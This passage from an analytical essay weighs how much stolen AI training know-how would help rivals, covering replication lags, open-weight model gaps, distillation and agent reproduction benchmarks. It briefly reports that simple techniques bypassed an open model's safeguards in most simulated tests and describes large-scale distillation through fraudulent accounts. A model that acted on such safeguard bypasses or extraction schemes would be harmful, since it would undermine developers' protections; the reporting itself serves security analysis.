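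According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that progress in algorithms had driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run.

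If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 29,000 of them would complete 10^26 operations in 100 days, and 2,900 would complete 10^25. A cluster of 29,000 chips is large, but well within reach of a big company or a wealthy state. If Kaplan is right, a thief with Anthropic's recipe wouldn't need the world's largest data centre to use it, and more actors could benefit from stealing it than people usually assume when they picture ever-larger training runs.

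However, the final run is only part of the cost. Kaplan added that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that presumably pays for serving customers. But a thief who stole a recipe would avoid the cost of the experiments that produced it, though not necessarily the cost of generating the synthetic data it requires.

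Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in the computing power used for experiments explains much of the company's recent progress. His model makes progress in methods proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. After accounting for growth in research compute, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance, compared with METR's estimate of about 80 per cent. On his view, much of the know-how a thief would take from Anthropic came from its use of computing power for research.

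Kaplan can see records that outsiders can't, so his statement deserves weight, but he doesn't give a yearly rate, and readers can't calculate one without knowing how much computing power each model used. Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, because it has been pressing for a lower threshold than the 10^26 operations that California and New York use in their AI laws. The statement doesn't contradict Ho and colleagues' finding that computing power mattered more than methods up to 2023, since they studied an earlier period and measured only how well models predict text.

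The published losses show how much developers gained after pretraining. 机器之心 reports that three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had the same pretraining loss of 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had almost identical losses but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored 137, less than o1. Better pretraining can't explain these differences. The gain came partly from know-how in reinforcement learning and partly from the extra computing power it uses, and the figures don't separate the two.

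Progress may also have sped up since the earlier estimates. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so the acceleration can't all be attributed to better methods. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in OpenAI's general capability scores.

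### Public methods and secret ones

Most of the progress in the historical estimates came from published methods. Ho and colleagues took their 2024 data from about 200 papers, and Patel and Han used only public recipes and datasets. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction were both published, so rivals could learn about them without stealing anything. The threefold yearly gain therefore measures how fast the whole field moved, not how much one company knew that its competitors did not.

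Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that theft "could compress years of AI progress". That would be true for a thief whose methods are years behind, but such a thief could close much of the gap by reading published work. The proper baseline is therefore the best recipe the thief could put together from public sources. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the baseline matters by following a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some parts of the network for each token. The compute saving grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two against an ordinary transformer.

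Outsiders can't estimate how much Anthropic's secrets are worth because Anthropic deleted material from METR's assessment. Developers now publish less than they did when the transformer appeared, so the share of know-how that is secret has probably grown, though no study has measured it.

It is equally unclear how much of the gain a thief could take in written form, because each estimate reflects results achieved by people who already knew how to make the methods work. Counting operations also leaves out a good deal of useful know-how, such as software that makes training faster without reducing the number of operations and design changes that mainly stop large runs from failing. Patel and Han think research on model design contributed mainly by making huge amounts of computing power usable. Some of that knowledge is in the infrastructure code and some is tacit.

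Minor settings can decide whether a method works. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer using SGD, an older procedure for adjusting the weights, with batches of more than 128 examples. For years researchers thought SGD was inferior to its modern replacement, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. A thief who knew to use SGD but didn't have those settings would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion.

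## How fast rivals catch up without stealing

Stealing a method can't save a rival more time than it would have needed to match the method by other means. The actual saving is smaller, because the theft happens some time after the discovery and the rival's engineers must then get the method to work. If a rival would have matched a method six months after its discovery, but steals it after two months and spends two more adapting it, it saves only two months.

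The replication lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it, roughly limits how much a secret is worth. The limit is only rough because a rival may match the capability at greater expense, in which case the stolen method would still save money after it had stopped saving time.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises Ben Cottier's 2022 study of how language models like OpenAI's GPT-3 spread. Cottier wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. He defined a GPT-3-like model as a network that uses all its parameters for every token, learned by predicting text, and took at least 10^23 operations to train. Seven of the nine met this definition.

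OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Seven months later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had trained a better model, Gopher. Meta was the first developer to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, and its OPT-175B appeared 23 months after the original. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded.

Those 23 months don't measure how hard the copying was, because most of the delay came before Meta started. Meta's project took about 78 days, 33 of them for training. Waiting also made the job cheaper. Cottier estimated that the computing for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. The difference was partly due to Meta's newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient.

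The cost of computing power held developers back most, followed by the difficulty of finding people who could train such large models. Data and algorithmic insights were much smaller obstacles, because data was comparatively cheap and most insights were public. Developers also published datasets, smaller models and training software, which helped others work towards replicating models that remained closed.

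DeepMind and Google's other AI teams already had the chips, engineers and data. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful and that making models larger brought such predictable benefits. OpenAI published that insight, which would otherwise have been its most important secret. Cottier guessed that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed about six months to discover either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months.

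He also estimated how far money could replace skill. With about $10 million for computing, a developer needed only about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training models of a billion parameters or more. With $2 million, it needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. The $8 million difference is a generous estimate of what a leading laboratory's know-how would have saved an imitator, because part of it reflects the lower cost of computing for a laboratory with its own chips.

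Publication dates can badly distort estimates of how far one lab lags another. DeepMind had Gopher in December 2020 but published it only a year later, and Cottier attributed nine months of that to deliberate or avoidable delay. The publication dates of GPT-3 and Gopher would put DeepMind 19 months behind OpenAI instead of seven. OpenAI also published the GPT-3 paper about four months later than necessary. Cottier left espionage and leaks by staff out of the study because they did not seem to have mattered, so his lags mostly describe a period when the leading labs explained their methods.

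### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 is a better test of secrecy because the company did not explain how it had trained the model. OpenAI released a preview of this reasoning model on 12 September 2024. It reported that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with public weights and a paper describing its training, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the same lag by comparing benchmark scores.

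OpenAI could hide how it trained its model, but rivals could see from the product that the method worked. DeepSeek still had to find its own way to train such a model, and its paper gave enough detail for other groups to start trying to reproduce the result.

R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, a general model released in December 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, scored V3 at 94.1 on a combination of benchmarks, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip use at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

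DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million figure for V3 left out its earlier research and its experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excluded salaries. In Cottier's estimates, the total computing cost for GPT-3 and for OPT-175B was about four times the cost of the final run. If the same ratio held for V3, DeepSeek spent over $20 million on computing, about $15 million of it on working out how to train the model. A thief with the training recipe would have saved that $15 million but still paid $5.6 million for the final run.

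### The lag in late 2026

Most current measurements of how far rivals trail the frontier compare the best open-weight model with the best closed ones. This comparison is a reasonable guide, although some rivals keep their best models closed too.

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, scored 337 on the index he uses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

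The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Moonshot had already launched the model as a service on 24 October, about 53 days after Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot, so chips alone don't determine who follows most closely, though Ergo may not be Amazon's best effort.

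A closed rival with plenty of chips can catch up even faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 on another index. Google released its model to the public on 13 October, six weeks after Fable 5.1.

That second index comes from the research group Epoch AI, which found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed model by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This test is generous, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch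 required the open model's central score to be higher.

### Cybersecurity

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares them on a version of Epoch AI's index restricted to that field. The best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart report that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

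The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar lag with its own tests. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two recent open models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

GLM-5.3 also shows how a dangerous ability can spread without anyone stealing the model that first had it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Its weights were public, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The researchers work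 for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI's index also places GLM-5.3 fairly close to Mythos Preview, which scored 165.

A criminal who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had free access to something close to it by September anyway, but those five months could be long enough to do a great deal of damage.

### Why the true gap may be larger

Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in September 2026 open models trailed by about seven months on a new test of whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture.

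| Source | Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Cybersecurity tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
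| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Open models also seem to trail closed ones in practical use. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, the open models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks closed models are generally more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he suggests that developers of closed models may also be able to train them directly on user feedback.

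Raschka and Epoch AI also miss part of the gap because they can only count from the day a closed model becomes available. Its developer may have had it for months by then and may be holding back something better. A thief inside the company could take the recipe during those months. OpenAI kept GPT-3 private for four months longer than it needed to. If a company keeps a new model private for four months and rivals match it three months after release, its lead lasts seven months. If methods improve threefold a year, a complete recipe stolen on the first day would multiply the thief's effective compute by 1.9, compared with 1.3 if only the three months after release are counted.

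### Chips, methods and capability

All these lags are in capability, which depends on chips as well as methods. A rival with few chips but a short lag must either have found methods at least as good as the leader's or have gained some of its capability in another way.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, almost level with the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released 173 days earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations for K2.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about eleven times as many. Progress in training methods over those 173 days would explain only part of that gap, since methods would have become 1.7 times as efficient if they improved threefold a year, or 2.3 times if they improved sixfold. If the figures are right, they lead to the odd result that Moonshot's methods were already well ahead of OpenAI's in August 2025, and it would have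 had little reason to steal them.

The figures may be wrong. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and K2.5 may be weaker in use than on benchmarks. But the puzzle extends beyond these two models. 4o4-ai reports that Lambert was surprised the leading closed models hadn't pulled further ahead in late 2025 and early 2026, given how much more computing power their developers had. One possible explanation is distillation. A model trained on a stronger model's answers benefits from computing power that someone else paid for, which isn't counted in its own total.

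### Distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities. It said they held more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating its terms of service and regional restrictions.

*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* repeats Anthropic's figures of more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and tool use, and DeepSeek on reasoning.

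At a guessed average of 5,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would contain 80 billion tokens. That is less than 1 per cent of the synthetic text that the K2 Team generated for its own models, so it could not have replaced pretraining. But a few thousand good examples can make a difference in post-training, and even DeepSeek's share would have been a large collection.

In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six developers, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and believe it has greatly shortened their development times. They also say DeepSeek used it in training both V3 and R1. If so, the most famous example of a rival catching up relied partly on copying.

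Before *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model would have contained some text written by other AI systems.

In reply to the charge, a Moonshot representative attributed the improvement in Kimi K3 to the company's own work on architecture, according to 佘 (2026), *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary on the release of K3.1 Pro. The commentary lists four of Moonshot's innovations, including a new form of attention and a new procedure for adjusting the weights, and correctly points out that nobody could have distilled these from another model. But a developer can design its own architecture and still train it on a competitor's answers.

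佘's better argument concerns timing. American developers tightened their defences against distillation in the summer and autumn of 2026, and Chinese companies then released no major model for two months. Many people took this as proof that the companies had depended on copying. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind at release, down from 95 days for K3 by Raschka's measure. If distillation were the core of Moonshot's strategy, one would expect the lag to have grown. But this is only one model, and Moonshot could have collected its data earlier or found ways round the new controls.

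Anthropic itself describes distillation as a common and legitimate training method, and Fortune (2026), reporting the February allegations, asked where standard industry practice begins. Lawful or not, distillation works only while the stronger model is on sale, and the follower learns what that model can do but not how to train the next one.

### Papers, new employers and undetected theft

Published research shortened the lag behind GPT-3, and it still helps rivals catch up, since DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much more about their methods than the leading American companies do. A secret can lose its value when an unrelated group publishes the same idea. The secret's owner may not know that rivals were already using it.

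Companies can also catch up lawfully by hiring from rivals. Employees who change jobs can use their skill and their sense of what is worth trying, though they may not take documents or trade secrets. Cottier estimated that about four people with two years' experience between them could reproduce GPT-3 on a $10 million budget, which suggests that a company may need only a few such hires. Former OpenAI employees, including Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, founded Anthropic in 2021, for example, and it became one of OpenAI's closest competitors.

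After its Llama models fell behind, Meta tried to catch up in the summer of 2025 by hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some on very large pay packages. In April 2026 its new model, Muse Spark, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, one point below GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released the previous month. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so it is hard to say how much the new staff contributed. But hiring can transfer tacit knowledge that a thief would not get by copying files.

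Undetected theft would also shorten the time rivals take to catch up, and benchmark scores can't be used to tell it from good research. When a developer publishes its method in full, outsiders can try to reproduce the result from public material. If they succeed, the developer didn't need stolen know-how, although it may have used some. Nobody can check a closed model this way.

### Two readings of a short lag

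One reading is that secrets are nearly worthless. If rivals are only three or four months behind, a complete recipe stolen today saves them three or four months, and a single idea saves less. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI kept the recipe for o1 secret, yet DeepSeek caught up in only 130 days. Aschenbrenner had expected secrecy to protect a lead of years.

Rivals may instead be close behind because know-how already leaks, as Aschenbrenner believed. On this view, a short lag is evidence of weak security, and the secrets would be worth far more if companies could keep them.

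One more theft may be worth fairly little to a rival even when stopping everything that reaches it from the leader would be worth a good deal to the leader. Suppose a rival is four months behind but would be twelve months behind if nothing reached it from the leader. If methods improve threefold a year, stealing today's complete recipe would multiply the rival's effective compute by 1.4. Cutting off everything that normally reaches it would set it back eight months and divide its effective compute by 2.1. If nothing is leaking, a cutoff would change nothing and the rival would still be four months behind.

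The evidence fits the first reading somewhat better. The visible success of GPT-3 and o1, published methods, and distillation could account for most of the catching up since 2020 without any stolen files. That doesn't rule out theft, and the estimate for GPT-3 allows for a lag of up to 18 months even without espionage. Even if the true figure is twelve months, better security would recover only the part of the eight months that is due to theft. A company can also publish less and limit what customers extract from its models, but it can't stop its engineers from changing jobs or its competitors from seeing that a new kind of model works.

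## Experiments in rebuilding a result from its description

A thief who steals documents but hires none of the people behind them is in much the same position as a researcher trying to rebuild a result from a published paper, because neither can ask the people who did the work for help. Researchers have measured how well people and AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) can rebuild results this way, and their findings give some idea of how useful a written description is by itself.

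These experiments could overstate or understate how hard it would be for a thief to rebuild a result. A thief may also get working code, logs and records of failed experiments, which most papers leave out. But a company's internal notes may be harder to follow than a paper, because employees write them for colleagues who already know the project.

### DeepSeek's method without DeepSeek's details

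DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 described its reinforcement learning method and reported a side experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, a public 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After training, that model scored 47 per cent on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. R1, a far larger model, scored about 80 per cent.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who worked mainly at TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, and Tsinghua University, described their attempt in *DAPO*. They started from the same public model and basic method but scored only 30. After making four changes, they scored 50 with half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

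The basic method, called GRPO, compares a model's answers with one another. The model attempts each problem 16 times, software marks the answers right or wrong, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. The four changes correct weaknesses in this procedure:

- A higher limit on increases. Training limits how far the probability of a token can move in one update. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, while one at 90 per cent can rise freely. The model soon stopped trying unusual steps, and its answers to some problems became nearly identical. The researchers raised the upper limit to 28 per cent and left the lower one alone.
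- Better selection of problems. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. The researchers discarded these problems and kept drawing new ones until the batch was full.
- Equal weight for every token. GRPO gave each answer the same weight, so a token in a long answer counted for less than one in a short answer. Weighting tokens equally lets the model learn more from long, careful reasoning and also corrects long stretches of gibberish more strongly.
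- Gentler treatment of long answers. The training software had penalised any answer that ran past the maximum length, even if the reasoning was sound. The researchers first left these answers out of the training signal. They then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows until the cut-off at 20,480.

The researchers added the changes one at a time. Leaving out the cut-off answers raised the score from 30 to 36, the higher limit raised it to 38, the gradual length penalty to 41, equal token weights to 42, and the selection of problems to 50. Adding the changes in a different order might have divided the 20-point gain differently among them.

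Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its paper, and cited several other groups that had similar trouble reproducing its results. The missing information may have been very short. Their own four changes are a few numbers, a filter and a different way of averaging, and can be described on one page.

DeepSeek probably didn't use the same four changes, given that the new recipe did better in half the steps. The two teams may also have trained on different problems. Yu and colleagues built their own set of 17,000 problems and rewrote many of them so that every answer was a whole number, which software can check reliably. The 17-point shortfall therefore reflects everything the first attempt lacked, including data, and can't be attributed to any single undisclosed technique.

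The shortfall didn't last long either. The *DAPO* paper is dated 17 March 2025, 56 days after DeepSeek released R1. Stealing DeepSeek's complete recipe on the day of that release would have saved an equally capable team at most eight weeks on this experiment. After that, anyone could use the new recipe, because the DAPO team published its code and data. The result is weaker evidence about the full-size R1, which was about twenty times larger and may have depended on other details.

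Some of what the team learned is harder to copy than a list of settings. Small differences in data or settings could grow during reinforcement learning and lead to very different results, and changes the researchers had good reason to think would help often didn't. A steadily rising reward often had little to do with accuracy on new problems. The team also watched the length of the answers and how varied the model's choices remained. A thief who ran the stolen recipe on different data would need to know which of these signs indicated a problem.

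### Hints of varying detail

*DAPO* compares a poor written account with a good result, but it doesn't show how much more detail would have helped. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of added detail directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3.

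The researchers, at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, turned 19 of the successive records into tasks. An AI agent received the training script for one record and had to match the speed of the next. It received either no hint or some combination of pseudocode (an outline of the changed program), a plain-text description and a short imitation of a research paper. The score was the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered. If the old record took ten minutes and the new one eight, an agent whose script took nine minutes would score 50 per cent.

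The researchers tried four models, each with five ways of organising the search for a solution. The ranges below cover the five search methods.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Text | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
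| Pseudocode and text | 27–38% | 20–28% | 12–24% | 9–30% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

Pseudocode helped OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest model overall, about twice as much as either kind of prose. This suggests that stealing a company's code would help a copier more than stealing its reports, even when both describe the same idea. But more material didn't always help. Adding text to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score with every search method. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried to write complicated changes and introduced errors.

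The agents began each task with a working program only one step behind the target, an advantage many thieves would lack. Zhao and colleagues removed this advantage in a further test, in which o3-mini had all three hints but had to build each record on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60 per cent of the second improvement when it started from the human program. Someone who steals a series of good ideas without the code that joins them may have the same problem, because small faults in each rebuilt step make the next one harder.

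Some improvements are not in any paper. Competitors cut the speedrun record by another 20 per cent over three months in 2025, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) notes that many of their changes appeared only in the shared code. An outsider who relied on a company's papers would miss changes of this kind, because the company's code, unlike the competition's, is not public.

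### Papers without their code

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) set a broader task in *PaperBench*. They asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference, writing all the code without looking at the original programs. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 separate requirements, and an AI judge marked the agents' work against each one.

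The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0 per cent. For comparison, the researchers recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, against 26.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1. o1 led at first because it wrote code quickly, but it made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

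The human score is an estimate of how far experts get in 48 hours, and they might have done much better with more time. But they also had help that a thief wouldn't have. Parts of the papers were vague, so Starace and colleagues gave both the humans and the agents written clarifications from the original authors. The team also found that the original authors' code was often incomplete or contained errors. A thief who takes a company's code could find the same faults and would have nobody to ask about them.

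These scores are now out of date. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published results for newer models on Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the test in which the judge reads the code but nobody runs it to check the results.

| Version of the test | Who attempted it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 20 papers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025 | 21.0% |
| Full, 3 papers | o1, 2025 | 26.6% |
| Full, 3 papers | Machine-learning PhDs, 2025 | 41.4% |
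| Code only, 20 papers | o1, 2025 | 43.4% |
| Code only | Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 80.3% |
| Code only | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 88.8% |
| Code only | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 90.5% |
| Code only | Qwen3.8-Max, 2026 | 93.0% |

The rise from 43.4 to 93.0 per cent took about 16 months. The human experts had to produce the results as well as the code, so the rise doesn't mean that models are now more than twice as good as they are. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between o1's scores on the two versions. Qwen also used a different AI judge, and newer models may have seen some of the original programs during training. Even so, writing the code for a published method is clearly much less of an obstacle than it was.

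The work is even easier for agents when they have the original code. In CORE-Bench, an older test, agents install and run a paper's code and report the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats that test as saturated, meaning that scores are close to the maximum.

### From small experiments to frontier runs

All these experiments are tiny compared with the training of a frontier model. A speedrun takes minutes on eight chips, and the agents in *PaperBench* had a single chip each. Some methods do carry over to larger models. The best-known example is Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights that came out of the speedrun. *Aster* (2026), a paper on an AI system for improving programs, notes that Moonshot AI later used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. But Muon made training unstable at larger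 scale, so Moonshot had to add a correction to the model's attention layers.

Other speedrun gains depend heavily on the particular program and chips. *Aster* cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds mainly by changing how the program moved data through the chip's memory. A thief with different chips might gain nothing from stealing such an improvement.

Small experiments are also easy to repeat, so a copier can make up for poor judgement with many attempts. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents tried to get the small model to its target loss in fewer steps. They could change the procedure for adjusting the weights, the training schedule and a few other settings. They made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, and the better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

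The search's 10,000 small runs used about 14,000 chip-hours in total, or 1.4 each. At the chip speed assumed earlier, one training run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours, 500 times that total. Nobody can search for the right settings by trial and error at that scale. A developer has to test ideas on small models, judge which will still work on a large one, and notice quickly if the large run is going wrong. Experienced staff are most valuable in that work, and none of these rebuilding experiments tests it.

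### AI agents in place of experienced staff

If an AI agent can supply the skills that a stolen document leaves out, a thief needs fewer experts. Evidence from 2026 suggests that agents can already do this for much of the routine work. Alibaba gave Qwen3.8-Max a recent paper on choosing training data for reasoning models, some chips and no starter code. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max* (2026) reports that the model reproduced all six of the paper's main results, then tried 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME 2024. The project took about 125 hours, 7,600 lines of code and 33 training jobs. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), a repost of Qwen's release notes, reports that the reproduction alone took about 37 hours and that the trained model had 8 billion parameters.

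Methods for selecting data are the kind of know-how a thief might steal. Alibaba chose this case to promote its model, so it doesn't show how often such attempts fail. But the company released the weights of the text-only model on which Qwen3.8-Max is based, so a thief can run a similar assistant privately.

*Athanor* (2026) goes further and describes a system in which agents carry out the whole of post-training with public data, for about $12,000 in chip time and model use. Once the agents could handle the practical work, the clearest remaining limit was the diversity of their ideas.

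Agents are less reliable when they have to decide whether a result is sound. In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on 93 papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, earned 59 per cent of the available marks on average but fully reproduced only 13 papers. It scored 73 per cent for building the scientific model and 69 per cent for running it, but 53 per cent for showing that the output supported the paper's claim. Some agents ran an experiment without errors but reached the wrong conclusion because they had set up the wrong physical system.

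These papers require specialised scientific software, so the scores may understate what the same agents can do in machine learning. A rebuilt training method is easier to check, because a developer can measure the new model's loss or test scores. The experience with *DAPO* suggests that this check works better at the end of a run than in the middle, when stopping would still save money.

Original research appears harder for agents than reproduction. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes a study in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days from the same starting point as two human teams preparing conference papers. The agent did a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers. The review also warns that an older model's score is a poor guide to how a newer one will perform, and several models stronger than Opus 4.8 have since appeared.

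Better agents could make stolen know-how either more or less valuable. They make it more valuable to a thief who has chips but few skilled staff, because agents can turn a description into working code and run the tests. If agents mainly lack ideas, a stolen recipe supplies them. But agents also help rivals find the same methods without stealing them. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later study of 18 models, the starting program needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in under nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap. The next best model, Claude Opus 5, closed 54 per cent.

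None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect found that the winning ingredients all resembled techniques already published. Agents may therefore soon be able to rediscover a secret that combines known techniques, which would shorten the time it stays secret. A secret based on a new idea should last longer, but agents would make it easier for a thief to use the stolen idea.

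Agents would help small groups mainly in post-training, since these groups still could not afford a large pretraining run. At a cost like the $12,000 in *Athanor*, a small group could afford to have agents apply stolen methods to a free public model, even if none of its members had ever trained one.

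## What stolen designs did for weapons programmes and manufacturers

Older espionage cases can show what happens when a government or a large company puts its full resources behind stolen documents. Experiments in rebuilding a small model from a paper can't, because they cost little. For the best-known espionage cases, histories, court records and archives show what the thief took, what the recipient already had and how the theft came to light. The time saved is less certain, because estimating it requires guessing how long the recipient would have taken alone.

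### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who joined Britain's atomic project during the Second World War and went with it to the United States. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, describes two sets of secrets that he passed to Moscow. One came from his work in New York in 1944 on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium. The other came from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, where he worked from August 1944 to June 1946.

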